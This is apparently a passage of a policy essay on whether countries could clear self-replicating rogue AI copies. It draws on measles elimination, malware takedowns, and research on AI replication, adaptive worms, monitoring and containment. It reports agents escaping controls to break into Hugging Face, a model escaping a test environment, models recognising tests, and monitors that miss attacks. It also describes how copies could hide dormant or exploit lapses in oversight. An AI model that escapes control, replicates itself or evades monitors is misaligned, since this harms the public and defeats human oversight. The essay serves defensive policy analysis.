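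Two leading AI companies had meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally named it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release. Both companies relaxed their rules while models went from almost always failing at replication to often succeeding, though replication may well be less dangerous than other abilities on their lists.

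The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctioning AI. It also reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This makes past results from replication tests harder to interpret, since a model might have done poorly because it recognised the test rather than because it lacked the ability.

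The report uses "loss of control" only for cases in which nobody controls an AI system and regaining control would take enormous resources or be impossible. A cleared jurisdiction with seven short-lived copies would not meet that definition, because each copy, though rogue until its takedown, would be routine to remove. The definition would apply to a country where b had overtaken d, or where there were more copies than investigators could handle.

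Real incidents have involved some of the steps a rogue AI would need. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Air and colleagues mention an Anthropic model that found and exploited real software flaws and got out of a closed test environment. That incident did not involve copying weights, and Axios does not report any copying in the Hugging Face case. Neither incident produced a self-sustaining population of copies, so they are evidence about break-ins and escapes but not about b.

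The companies' responses suggest how fast takedowns could be under good conditions. OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If every rogue copy lasted only half an hour, d would be about 1,460 a month, and copies would be removed faster than they could plausibly multiply. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the company already knew about the breach when it made that assessment, and the monitor works only on agents that OpenAI runs, so it would not cover a copy on somebody else's hardware.

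Detection is unreliable even inside a company. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to catch each one. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time, Axios reports. If each attempt had an even chance of success, ten attempts would catch nearly all the attacks, but repeated attempts made no difference for the 20 that were always missed. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

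The same would be true of a country's takedown rate. Investigators can time only the copies they find, which are mostly the easy ones. If half of all copies lasted two weeks and the other half went unnoticed, investigators would estimate d at 2 while the hidden half multiplied.

### Proposals for removing rogue AI

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a rogue AI into containment and neutralisation. Containment cuts off what the AI needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Neutralisation removes the AI. The paper's central rule is that neutralisation must be complete before anyone relaxes containment, because otherwise the situation returns to where it started.

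The arrival model shows when this rule matters. Suppose b is normally 3 and d is 2, and the population has grown to 1,000 copies. The authorities then cut networks so thoroughly that all copying and arrivals stop, while takedowns continue at the same rate. After three months, only two or three copies remain. If the authorities then restore the networks without changing anything else, the population returns to 1,000 within about six months, even with no arrivals from abroad. Removing the last two or three copies would have prevented this regrowth, at least until the next arrival.

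Suppose d already exceeds b, as in the example with seven copies. Cutting the country off from the world for three months would probably leave it with no copies, but once it reconnected, arrivals would bring the average number back above six within two months. A temporary shutdown would therefore be very expensive and achieve almost nothing. Containment is useful against a population that is growing or has overwhelmed investigators, and its lasting benefit depends on whether the authorities use the time to raise d or lower b.

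Neutralisation is hardest when the AI resists it. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart after the emergency. These are stored copies in the terms used above, so taking down running copies does not remove them. Two sure remedies are to keep containment in place indefinitely and to replace the affected computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any society would replace its infrastructure unless the harm had already come close to threatening human survival.

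The framework grades containment measures by how much they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility. Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power supplies, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. A cleared jurisdiction would need to keep its routine takedowns in Class 0, since no country could disrupt its networks 13 times a month. That may be hard in what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm, where many unsophisticated copies run on cloud services and consumer devices, and their number and spread make them difficult to eradicate.

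The framework does not solve the problem of holdout jurisdictions. Gruetzemacher notes that removing an AI that has spread across borders would take either international coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics aside. If copies keep running abroad, a cleared country can never complete neutralisation in the strict sense. If it followed the rule literally, it would have to stay disconnected for as long as any holdout remained. It would be more practical to reconnect once d was safely above b at home and accept that copies would keep arriving.

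Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looks at what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, considers three options that one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly:

- setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area
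- shutting down the global internet
- releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

The pulse would destroy hosts, the shutdown would reduce copying and arrivals, and the AI tools would raise the takedown rate. Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult. One kind of AI tool would hunt down rogue copies. Another would spread quickly and compete with them for computing power, although Vermeer is unsure it could succeed. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting, so using one would mean releasing a second AI that might also be hard to stop. These measures are last resorts for a crisis, and none could serve as the regular system of takedowns that keeps a country clear.

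RAND has also run exercises on how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, seven of them senior, and most of the rest were RAND analysts. They played a committee advising the president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

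Participants in every session argued about who or what had launched the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could lead its most important potential partner to refuse to cooperate. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

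Participants also found that the United States had few ways to respond. The government could not readily shut down selected systems, did not know which ones were most vulnerable, and depended on private companies for access and expertise. It would also need help from foreign manufacturers, which would have made some of the robots. Participants said the country had no detailed plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

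That pessimism arose partly because participants entered the exercise after the agents had already spread worldwide. The sessions were also discussions, so they show what experienced people thought was missing but did not test how well a takedown would work. Even so, the gaps participants identified would reduce d in a small outbreak too, because an investigator who needs a company's permission and help to remove a copy will take longer however many copies there are.

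Reid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in the ordinary use of AI agents. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop any of them, but when agents from many organisations interact on the open internet, no central authority governs them all. Often no single organisation can apply the controls that would work. A national takedown programme would have to create that authority, at least for hosts within the country's borders.

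### Where the hosts are

Whether a group of countries could remove most rogue copies depends partly on where the hardware is. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A clearing agreement without the United States would leave out most of the hardware. One that included the United States but not China would leave out up to 28%, depending on who else joined.

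Ownership of AI computing power is similarly uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so if the US government could require them to search their systems, the search would reach hosts in many countries without the need to ask each country. But these companies do not necessarily know what their computers are doing, because they rent much of the hardware to customers. The monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic have built covers only their own agents, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading AI developers.

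Very large sites would be the easiest to inspect. By late November 2026 Epoch AI had used satellite images and permits to map 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest, all in the United States, had 28% of that capacity. The biggest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Texas has 15 of the mapped sites, and Malaysia has at least two. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September, when it had 86 sites. More than half was therefore at sites that this survey, the most thorough public one, had not mapped.

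Some of the hardware is also not where official records place it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Owners who have hidden their chips from one government are unlikely to invite another government to search those chips for rogue AI.

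These shares matter most for a rogue AI that needs a lot of computing power. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A thousand copies of a small model, each needing one chip, would use about 0.006% of that. They could fit in one modest data centre, and the United States alone has 5,427 data centres of all kinds. If each copy needed thousands of chips, the AI would have far fewer places to hide, and the large companies would probably notice the missing capacity or the unpaid bill.

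In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed that advanced chips stop working without a valid licence, Axios reports. Authorities could then disable a host without finding the building it was in. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need to be made harder to get round, and countries would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the mechanism. The proposal would not affect ordinary chips already in use.

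Whether a country stays clear could depend on machines outside the large data centres. Suppose that of ten arrivals a month, nine start in well-run data centres, where a copy lasts six days, and one starts on poorly monitored machines, where d is only 0.3. Suppose also that b is 0.5 everywhere and that copies spread only among machines of the same kind. The data centres would then have about two running copies at any time, while the poorly monitored machines would have about 50 after one year and 600 after two. Like an immunity gap, the poorly monitored machines could sustain the spread even if the figures from everywhere else looked reassuring.

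## What happened when malware was cleared from some networks but not others

No country has had to clear a self-sustaining rogue AI, but many have tried to clear malware (malicious software) while it was still common abroad. The malware most comparable to a rogue AI is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Criminals use worms and other malware to build botnets, sets of infected machines they command remotely. Defenders can cut off the criminals with a sinkhole, a server that captures the traffic infected machines send to their operators. The machines stay infected, but defenders can use the sinkhole's logs to estimate how many there are and where.

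### Conficker: a worm without operators

The Conficker worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, just after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Two months later, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Microsoft, security companies and internet registries then took over most of the web domains through which the operators sent instructions. The operators briefly regained control of part of the botnet in spring 2009 and used it to sell fake anti-virus software. They later abandoned the botnet, but the worm kept spreading.

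*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole logs to track Conficker in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. For each country, it divided the average number of internet addresses seen per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. It used hourly counts because the logs record addresses rather than machines. A German home connection typically changed its address every day, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would have made Germany look much worse than it was.

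Infections rose in every country, levelled off, typically around the end of 2010, and then declined by a fairly steady percentage each week. In the median country they fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected six years after the sinkhole began.

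These figures measure the net decline in infected machines, after counting reinfections. If we ignore arrivals from abroad, they are estimates of d − b, the takedown rate minus the copying rate from the previous section. The estimate for the median country is about 0.04 a month, compared with 1.5 in the example of a country with seven running copies.

Several countries had set up national programmes in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. The p-value was 0.54, so a difference at least this large would arise more than half the time even if the programmes had no effect. But only six or seven countries had programmes, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's work on Conficker came before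 the centre opened in 2010. And some providers may have ignored the infections because a botnet without operators seemed harmless.

That was a risky judgement, because a machine with one infection is often open to others. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. The overlap was 6% when compared day by day, still far more than chance would produce.

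The Netherlands offers a hint that clearing one part of a network can work. Its two largest internet providers ran their own clean-up programmes, and the share of Dutch infections on consumer providers' networks dropped from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. If infections on other Dutch networks halved in that time, those on the consumer networks must have fallen by almost 90%. Infected machines elsewhere evidently did not bring infections on the cleaned networks back to their earlier level. But no other country with a programme showed a shift of this size. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a later Dutch programme, found that the country as a whole cleaned up Conficker only somewhat faster than its peers.

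Levels of software piracy and technological development explained much more, accounting for 78% of the variation in countries' peak infection levels after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, the peak was 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy, probably in part because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates. Finland had low infection rates for years, which Asghari and colleagues credit to its long-running system for notifying owners, but the country's wealth may also have helped.

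In many countries the Conficker worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected. The machines that stayed infected were disproportionately ones that nobody was maintaining. Two North American internet providers reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

### Mozi: infections that keep renewing themselves

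Conficker declined, but Mozi, a botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices, has barely shrunk. Infected devices pass the malware directly to one another, so there is no central server to seize. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update designed to shut it down.

*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. An earlier study had counted about 17,000 in 2022. *MoZombie* found no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, so nobody appeared to be running it. The monitoring began only in 2025, so it is unclear whether the update removed few infections or removed many that later came back.

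The total number of infections was stable, although the average infection lasted only about two days. That implies a takedown rate of about 15 a month, far higher than any in the previous section's table, but new infections replaced the lost ones just as quickly. The true turnover may be slower, because a device that stopped contacting the monitored addresses would look as if it had recovered. Removing malware quickly achieves little if the device remains vulnerable and other infected devices can still reach it.

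In September 2025, infections rose sharply in Pakistan, where the number of infected addresses at one internet provider went from 4 to 1,014. The Mozi malware had not changed, and Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, insecure devices had joined the network. If so, the devices added new hosts to a population that had seemed stable, as births do for measles.

### Emotet: removed from its victims, then rebuilt

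Emotet was a botnet that other criminals used for theft and extortion. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took control of its infrastructure, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police identified two participants. Immunity's *Daily Diary #390* describes how the German police used the captured system that April to uninstall Emotet from infected computers. Computers infected with Conficker never had such a thorough clean-up.

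Security researchers had seen nothing new from the Emotet botnet for months when a fresh version began to reach computers on 14 November 2021. Its timestamp showed that it had been compiled that same evening (cyber.wtf, *tl;dr*, 2021). It arrived through TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived a takedown in October 2020. TrickBot still affected about 5% of organisations worldwide, according to a count cited in *Emotet malware returns* (Tavares, 2022).

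Emotet's old infections therefore cannot explain its return. Somebody had kept a copy of the code, added a few commands and found another botnet to distribute it. That was probably someone from the original group, though these reports do not prove it. Computers infected with TrickBot also mattered, because police had cleared Emotet from computers worldwide but left TrickBot, which could reinstall it.

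### Lumma Stealer: measurements before and after

Lumma Stealer collects passwords and other data from infected computers but does not spread by itself. Its developers rent it to other criminals, who trick people into installing it. Between mid-March and mid-May 2025, it infected more than 394,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. In May, Microsoft and authorities in the United States, Europe and Japan seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web domains and cut the infected computers off from its operators.

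Two security companies measured what happened next and got different results. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted fell slightly in May and was back to its usual level in June and July. ESET counted more than 60,000 detections in the first half of 2025 and fewer than 9,000 from June to November, a drop of 86%.

ESET also reports that detections soon returned to levels similar to those before the takedown. Those levels must have been below the average for the first half of the year, because one month at that average would have produced more detections than ESET counted in the following six months. Lumma may already have been declining just before the takedown. The two companies have different customers and count different things, so the safest conclusion is that Lumma came back within weeks but did not regain its earlier scale on ESET's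 measure.

The police probably didn't cause all of the decline. In September somebody stole the operators' accounts on Telegram, a messaging service, and a website published what it claimed were their names and home addresses. Trend Micro links this exposure to a marked fall in activity, as customers moved to rival products such as Vidar and StealC. But ESET found that the number of web domains Lumma used to control infected computers had returned to its earlier level by 7 October. In a review of 2025, Recorded Future (2026) called Lumma resilient but found that Vidar had outperformed it. Overall, password theft therefore probably fell much less than Lumma's activity did.

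Lumma returned because its operators were still free. Microsoft said the main developer is based in Russia and cited the case as a reason for governments to deal with safe havens. The developer claimed that police had erased the main server's disks remotely but could not confiscate the machine because it was outside their jurisdiction. The operators then moved much of their infrastructure to Russian hosting companies. ESET found that they hardly changed the malware, so new code had little to do with its recovery.

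Police have since acted twice against StealC, one of the products that gained Lumma's customers. The first operation was in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Five months later, police dismantled another 102 servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). It is unclear whether the operators had rebuilt these servers or police had missed them in June.

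### What the cases show about partial clearing

Sality, one of the oldest botnets, will show whether malware can come back when its operator and some infections survive. It began in 2003 as a virus in shared files and at its peak gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The widely reported figure of 11 million counts internet addresses rather than machines. On 31 August 2026, authorities and the security company CrowdStrike cut the operator off from the remaining 15,000 or so infected computers.

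*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike considers the Sality botnet irrecoverable. But *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that police made no arrests and that the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in Russia, could still build a new botnet. Internet providers are helping to find and clean the infected computers. If the cleanup proceeds at the median rate for Conficker, about 1,400 computers will still be infected five years from now.

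| Malware | Did infections survive? | Did operators survive? | Was there new code? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Yes | They abandoned it | Not after 2009 | Slow decline |
| Mozi | Yes, or devices caught it again | No sign of them | No | Roughly stable in 2025 |
| Emotet | Probably few | Probably | Yes | Back after ten months |
| Lumma Stealer | Yes, but cut off | Yes | Very little | Back within weeks, later much reduced |
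| Sality | Yes, but cut off | Yes | None reported | Too early to tell |

Operators who remained active caused the two clear comebacks, while surviving infections mostly let the malware persist. A safe haven for malware developers is therefore a greater threat to elimination than a country that still has measles. A country with little measles exports few cases, so its neighbours become safer as its outbreak shrinks. A malware developer needs only one copy of the code and somewhere to work to start infecting computers in every country again, even after police have removed nearly all the old infections.

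Takedowns were still worthwhile. Emotet was gone for most of a year, and Lumma lost customers who may never return. The record may also understate how well takedowns work, since researchers have little to write about malware that disappears for good. But none of these operations tried to keep a whole country clear while malware circulated abroad. Police mostly attacked the operators' control of infected machines, and the Dutch figures for Conficker are the closest evidence here to a test of local clearing.

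### How malware differs from a rogue AI

Malware is small enough to run on almost any computer, and Mozi survives on cheap devices that their owners rarely think about. A capable AI model needs far more memory and processing power, so most of these devices could not run one. Malware's survival on them is therefore weak evidence that a large model could persist in the same way. It is better evidence about small models that can run on consumer hardware.

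Malware is hard to compare with rogue AI because it relies on human operators. Conficker and Mozi could not adapt once people stopped updating them, so they depended on a supply of old, unpatched machines. Lumma and Emotet recovered because people rebuilt them. A capable rogue AI might do that work itself, and every surviving copy would then be an operator too. Even a takedown that removed 99% of the copies might leave the AI with all the skill it needed to start again. Police would also have no operators to arrest or name publicly, though exposing operators' names seems to have hurt Lumma badly.

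Malware that uses AI does not yet fill this gap in the evidence. According to ESET, it was still rare in the first half of 2026. ESET's example, an Android program called PromptSpy, uses Google's Gemini model to navigate a phone's screen. PromptSpy does not carry its own model, so Google could disable this navigation by cutting off its access to Gemini.

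## Does the measles record show that regional clearing of AI would fail?

The argument that it would fail has five premises and a conclusion:

1. While copies run in holdout jurisdictions, some will keep arriving in cleared ones.
2. An arrival takes hold only where it finds open hosts.
3. Good defences can stop arrivals from building up a self-sustaining population for many years.
4. Countries let their defences slip once the threat looks rare.
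5. Copies harm a country only by running inside it.
6. A cleared country is therefore safe only while it keeps up its defences, and lasting safety means either defending forever or removing copies everywhere.

Every premise is true of measles if we replace "copies" with "cases" and "open hosts" with "people without immunity". Whether the record in the Americas counts as failure depends on the aim. Imported cases never stopped, and the region has lost its elimination status twice. But annual cases stayed below 1% of their 1990 level for more than a decade, so elimination was well worth having even though it did not last.

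Nobody seems to have published the argument about AI in this form. Researchers have argued separately for some of its parts, for example that models can copy themselves across borders and adapt their attacks. The comparisons with measles and the calculations with copying and takedown rates are inferences.

### Arrivals from holdout jurisdictions

Travellers kept bringing measles into the Americas after elimination, and software crosses borders more easily than people do. In one test, Air and colleagues gave a model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Within three hours the model had spread to the United States, Finland and India, one after another, with no further human help. The researchers had put a known weakness on each target machine and told the model where to find it, so the test shows only that distance is no obstacle.

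One objection is that governments can filter network traffic much more thoroughly than they can screen travellers. Weights are also conspicuously large, at about 119 gigabytes for the biggest model that copied itself in those tests. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) discusses a defence called egress limiting, which caps the total data that can leave a data centre. A 10-gigabyte cap would limit any theft to 10 gigabytes, whatever method the thief used. The cap can be strict because the text customers receive is much easier to compress than weights.

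In the strictest version, the most capable model would only answer yes-or-no questions from a weaker model, which would write the full replies. Ten such answers let the weaker model solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that previously only the stronger model could solve, depending on the test. On the easier tests, much of that gain came from the weaker model checking its own work.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights inside a guarded building, but a holdout jurisdiction has no reason to impose them. Cleared countries would have to filter incoming data instead, and Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine in the industry. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could compress weights far more than standard practice suggests, so weights may also be harder to spot than they seem.

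A bigger problem is that many weights are already public. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the model downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the attacking machine. With a published model, the small program that starts the download might be all that crosses the border, so a filter would have to catch that program. Filtering could make arrivals rare if the rogue AI's weights were secret and large, but it would do much less against one built on a public model.

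Copies might also not try to spread. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' success at it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is somewhat reassuring about a first escape, but less so about an established population in a holdout jurisdiction, because if a population has lasted there by copying itself, its copies do replicate, whether by choice or because somebody instructed them to.

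### Open hosts

Measles reached both Colombia and Brazil from Venezuela, but it became endemic only in Brazil, probably because more people there lacked immunity. Rogue AI would similarly need machines it could break into or rent, but unlike an infected traveller, it could search for vulnerable ones.

The poorly vaccinated community in the earlier example has 2% of the country's population. If 60 importations a year land at random, an average of 1.2 reach that community. If all 60 could seek it out, it would face 50 times as many. A country with good average protection could, by luck, go years without a measles outbreak, but it would have an outbreak much sooner if arrivals could search for poorly protected communities.

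*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI could adapt to whatever machines it finds. The researchers built an experimental worm around a public model that runs on a single data-centre chip. They kept it on an isolated network and withheld details that would help anyone copy it. The worm examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it. When one copy failed, others tried different approaches. In 15 week-long runs, the worm spread to an average of 20 of the network's 33 machines.

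But every machine on that network had at least one weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-defended network. Air and colleagues did not test this either, since they supplied the targets' addresses. AI is still likely to be able to find such machines to some extent, and newer models would probably do better than the small ones in these experiments.

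Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders use the same kind of AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does. Owners have an advantage over health departments because they can inspect their own machines openly and install updates without asking anyone, whereas a health department needs each person's consent to vaccinate. They lose that advantage when they take no interest, as with the customers who ignored repeated warnings about Conficker. The premise therefore still holds, but a cleared country would have to worry even more about its worst-maintained machines than a country without measles worries about its immunity gaps.

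### Holding growth down

Measles vaccination usually protects people for life, and after more than sixty years no strain has emerged that escapes it. A software patch protects a computer only against the flaws it fixes. According to Guan and colleagues, earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited was enough to stop them. Their worm could read public notices about new flaws, and it succeeded in 61% of its attempts against three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended.

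These experiments allow a rough estimate of how good defences would need to be. Growth from one copy to about 21 in a week works out at about 13 new copies per copy per month. Call this b₀, the copying rate when every machine is open. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If removal followed at once, the takedown rate d would be about 3 a month. If a share p of machines is closed to the AI, and copying slows in proportion, then

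b = b₀ × (1 − p),

and takedowns outpace copying when

p > 1 − d/b₀ = 1 − 3/13 = 77%.

This is the counterpart of the herd immunity threshold, and it is lower than the 92% to 94% needed for measles. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a small, undefended network, and copying could be much faster elsewhere. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests. If b₀ were 100 a month, the threshold would be 97%.

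The share of closed machines can also fall overnight. If 90% of machines are closed, b₀ is 13, d is 3 and ten copies arrive each month, the country has about six running copies on average. Now suppose the AI learns an attack that works on another 30% of machines, leaving only 60% closed. The number of copies reaches about 13 before falling again if owners install a fix within a week, 90 if they take a month, and about 7,700 if they take three months. Measles immunity declines slowly, mainly as new children are born, so health departments have years to notice a problem that could develop in weeks with AI.

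The best reply to this objection is that the hardware a capable AI needs is scarce and well maintained. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own most of it, and they can update huge numbers of machines within days, much faster than a vaccination programme can protect a whole population. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that power and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades, but notes that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much more resilient. Most of the machines that go unpatched longest do not have AI chips.

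Scarce hardware is a weaker protection against small models. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years, and a single chip of most of these types could run their worm's model. If only one in a thousand were open to infection, that would still be at least 15,000 hosts. The worm also spread to devices without such chips, which sent their queries to infected machines that had them. If defenders took down the machines with chips, the other devices would have no model to use unless they could reach one in a holdout jurisdiction.

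Dividing a network into small segments limits how far any copy of a rogue AI can spread, even if its attack is new. Guan and colleagues let every machine in their test network reach every other, which they call a worst case. Segmentation would lower transmission for as long as it stays in place, rather like the better housing that keeps malaria from returning.

These replies make long suppression plausible for an AI that needs a lot of hardware. For an AI that can run on a single chip, there is no record of suppression close to the Americas' 15 years without endemic measles, and Conficker's slow decline is not encouraging.

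### Lapses in effort

The measles record strongly supports the premise that people become less vigilant after a region is cleared. São Paulo skipped a vaccination campaign, and vaccination among American kindergarten children has recently declined. It is unclear whether a rogue AI, as an active adversary, would keep people alert or exploit their inattention.

An AI that robbed banks every month would be hard to forget. Investigators in a cleared country would carry out takedowns every month, so they would always have recent cases to show their funders. Unlike measles vaccination, computer security also has an everyday use, protecting companies against human criminals, so companies would keep paying for much of it even if they stopped thinking about rogue AI.

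But the neglect of Conficker suggests that people pay attention to harm rather than infection, so an AI could try to survive by seeming harmless. The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns about could come with a program that follows the news and restarts the AI when the authorities appear to be relaxing their emergency measures. Gruetzemacher also expects that a contained AI would probably stay hidden, which would tempt people to restore the networks too soon.

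Nobody has observed such behaviour outside thought experiments, and a running copy that does nothing suspicious cannot break into new hosts or steal money to rent them. If thousands of copies had to stay quiet, a single careless one could alert defenders. However, copies of the same model in similar situations might make the same choice without communicating, so they could keep quiet more reliably than a criminal gang, and stored copies that aren't running do nothing that could give them away.

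If an AI could wait in this way, a lapse would be more dangerous than it is with measles. After vaccination coverage falls, a country may have years to repair the gap before an infected traveller reaches a vulnerable community. An AI watching for the lapse would leave no time for repair. A long quiet period would also be weaker evidence of safety, because the AI could be waiting for better conditions, which measles cannot do.

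Automatic defences would help, since nobody has to renew the decision to use them. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers that disconnect AI systems when they pass a preset limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. However, these circuit breakers are mainly meant for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. Against a hostile AI, which would adapt, Gruetzemacher recommends measures that officials deliberately escalate and maintain. Those measures depend on continued political attention, which the measles record suggests will fade.

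### Harm from abroad

Measles abroad, however widespread, cannot make anyone in the Americas ill unless the virus travels there. This is the premise that fails most clearly for AI.

An AI can attack a country over the internet even if no copy of it runs there. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an unleashed AI with North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They say such an AI might copy itself to scattered data centres, steal money to fund larger projects, and break into cameras and private messages to find material for blackmail.

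Stopping measles transmission at home removes nearly all of the danger, but clearing rogue AI from a country would remove less of it if copies abroad could still attack. Suppose copies were spread across the world in proportion to computing power, and the United States, which has about 72% of it, removed every copy on its own territory. If the remaining copies could attack American targets just as well from abroad, the threat to Americans would fall by about 72%, however good the country became at stopping new arrivals. It would fall by less if the displaced copies found hosts elsewhere.

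A 72% reduction would still help a great deal, because fewer copies can do less work and an AI that could not use American hardware would have to compete for scarcer chips elsewhere. Clearing would also remove copies already behind a country's network filters.

An AI needs a machine in a region to do physical harm there, but it can control that machine from elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that hacks humanoid robots to gain a physical foothold, and the weights controlling those robots could be anywhere with a fast enough connection. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation, with the check in the hardware, where software cannot override it. That safeguard would work the same way whether the attacking copy was in the next room or in a holdout jurisdiction.

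### Global removal or permanent defence

Rogue AI can do harm from abroad, so a country could remove every arriving copy within an hour and still lose money and data to copies elsewhere. Besides clearing arrivals indefinitely, it would need lasting protection for its banks, hospitals and power grid. It already needs much of that protection against human attackers, but a large population of capable copies could strain it much more.

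Removing every running copy of a rogue AI worldwide would be less final than eradicating a disease, because anyone who had kept the weights could start it again, perhaps from inside a cleared country. Removal might be final only if the weights had never spread widely, and it would be very hard to verify that nobody had kept a file.

Countries therefore do not really have a choice between permanent defence and global removal of a rogue AI, because they would need some permanent defence whether or not copies remained abroad. Global removal would still end arrivals and foreign attacks for as long as it lasted, but countries could not drop their defences as they dropped smallpox vaccination. This weakens the economic case for pursuing the last copy of an AI, though each surviving copy could be much more dangerous than one case of measles.

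Cleared countries may have more influence over holdouts with rogue AI than with measles, because their companies may operate data centres there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that states hosting AI hardware are better placed to impose rules on AI systems than states that do not. American operators give the United States some of the same power abroad. If it could require them to remove rogue copies from their foreign sites, parts of a country could sometimes be cleared even if its government refused to act. The United States would still need others to clear the remaining 52%.

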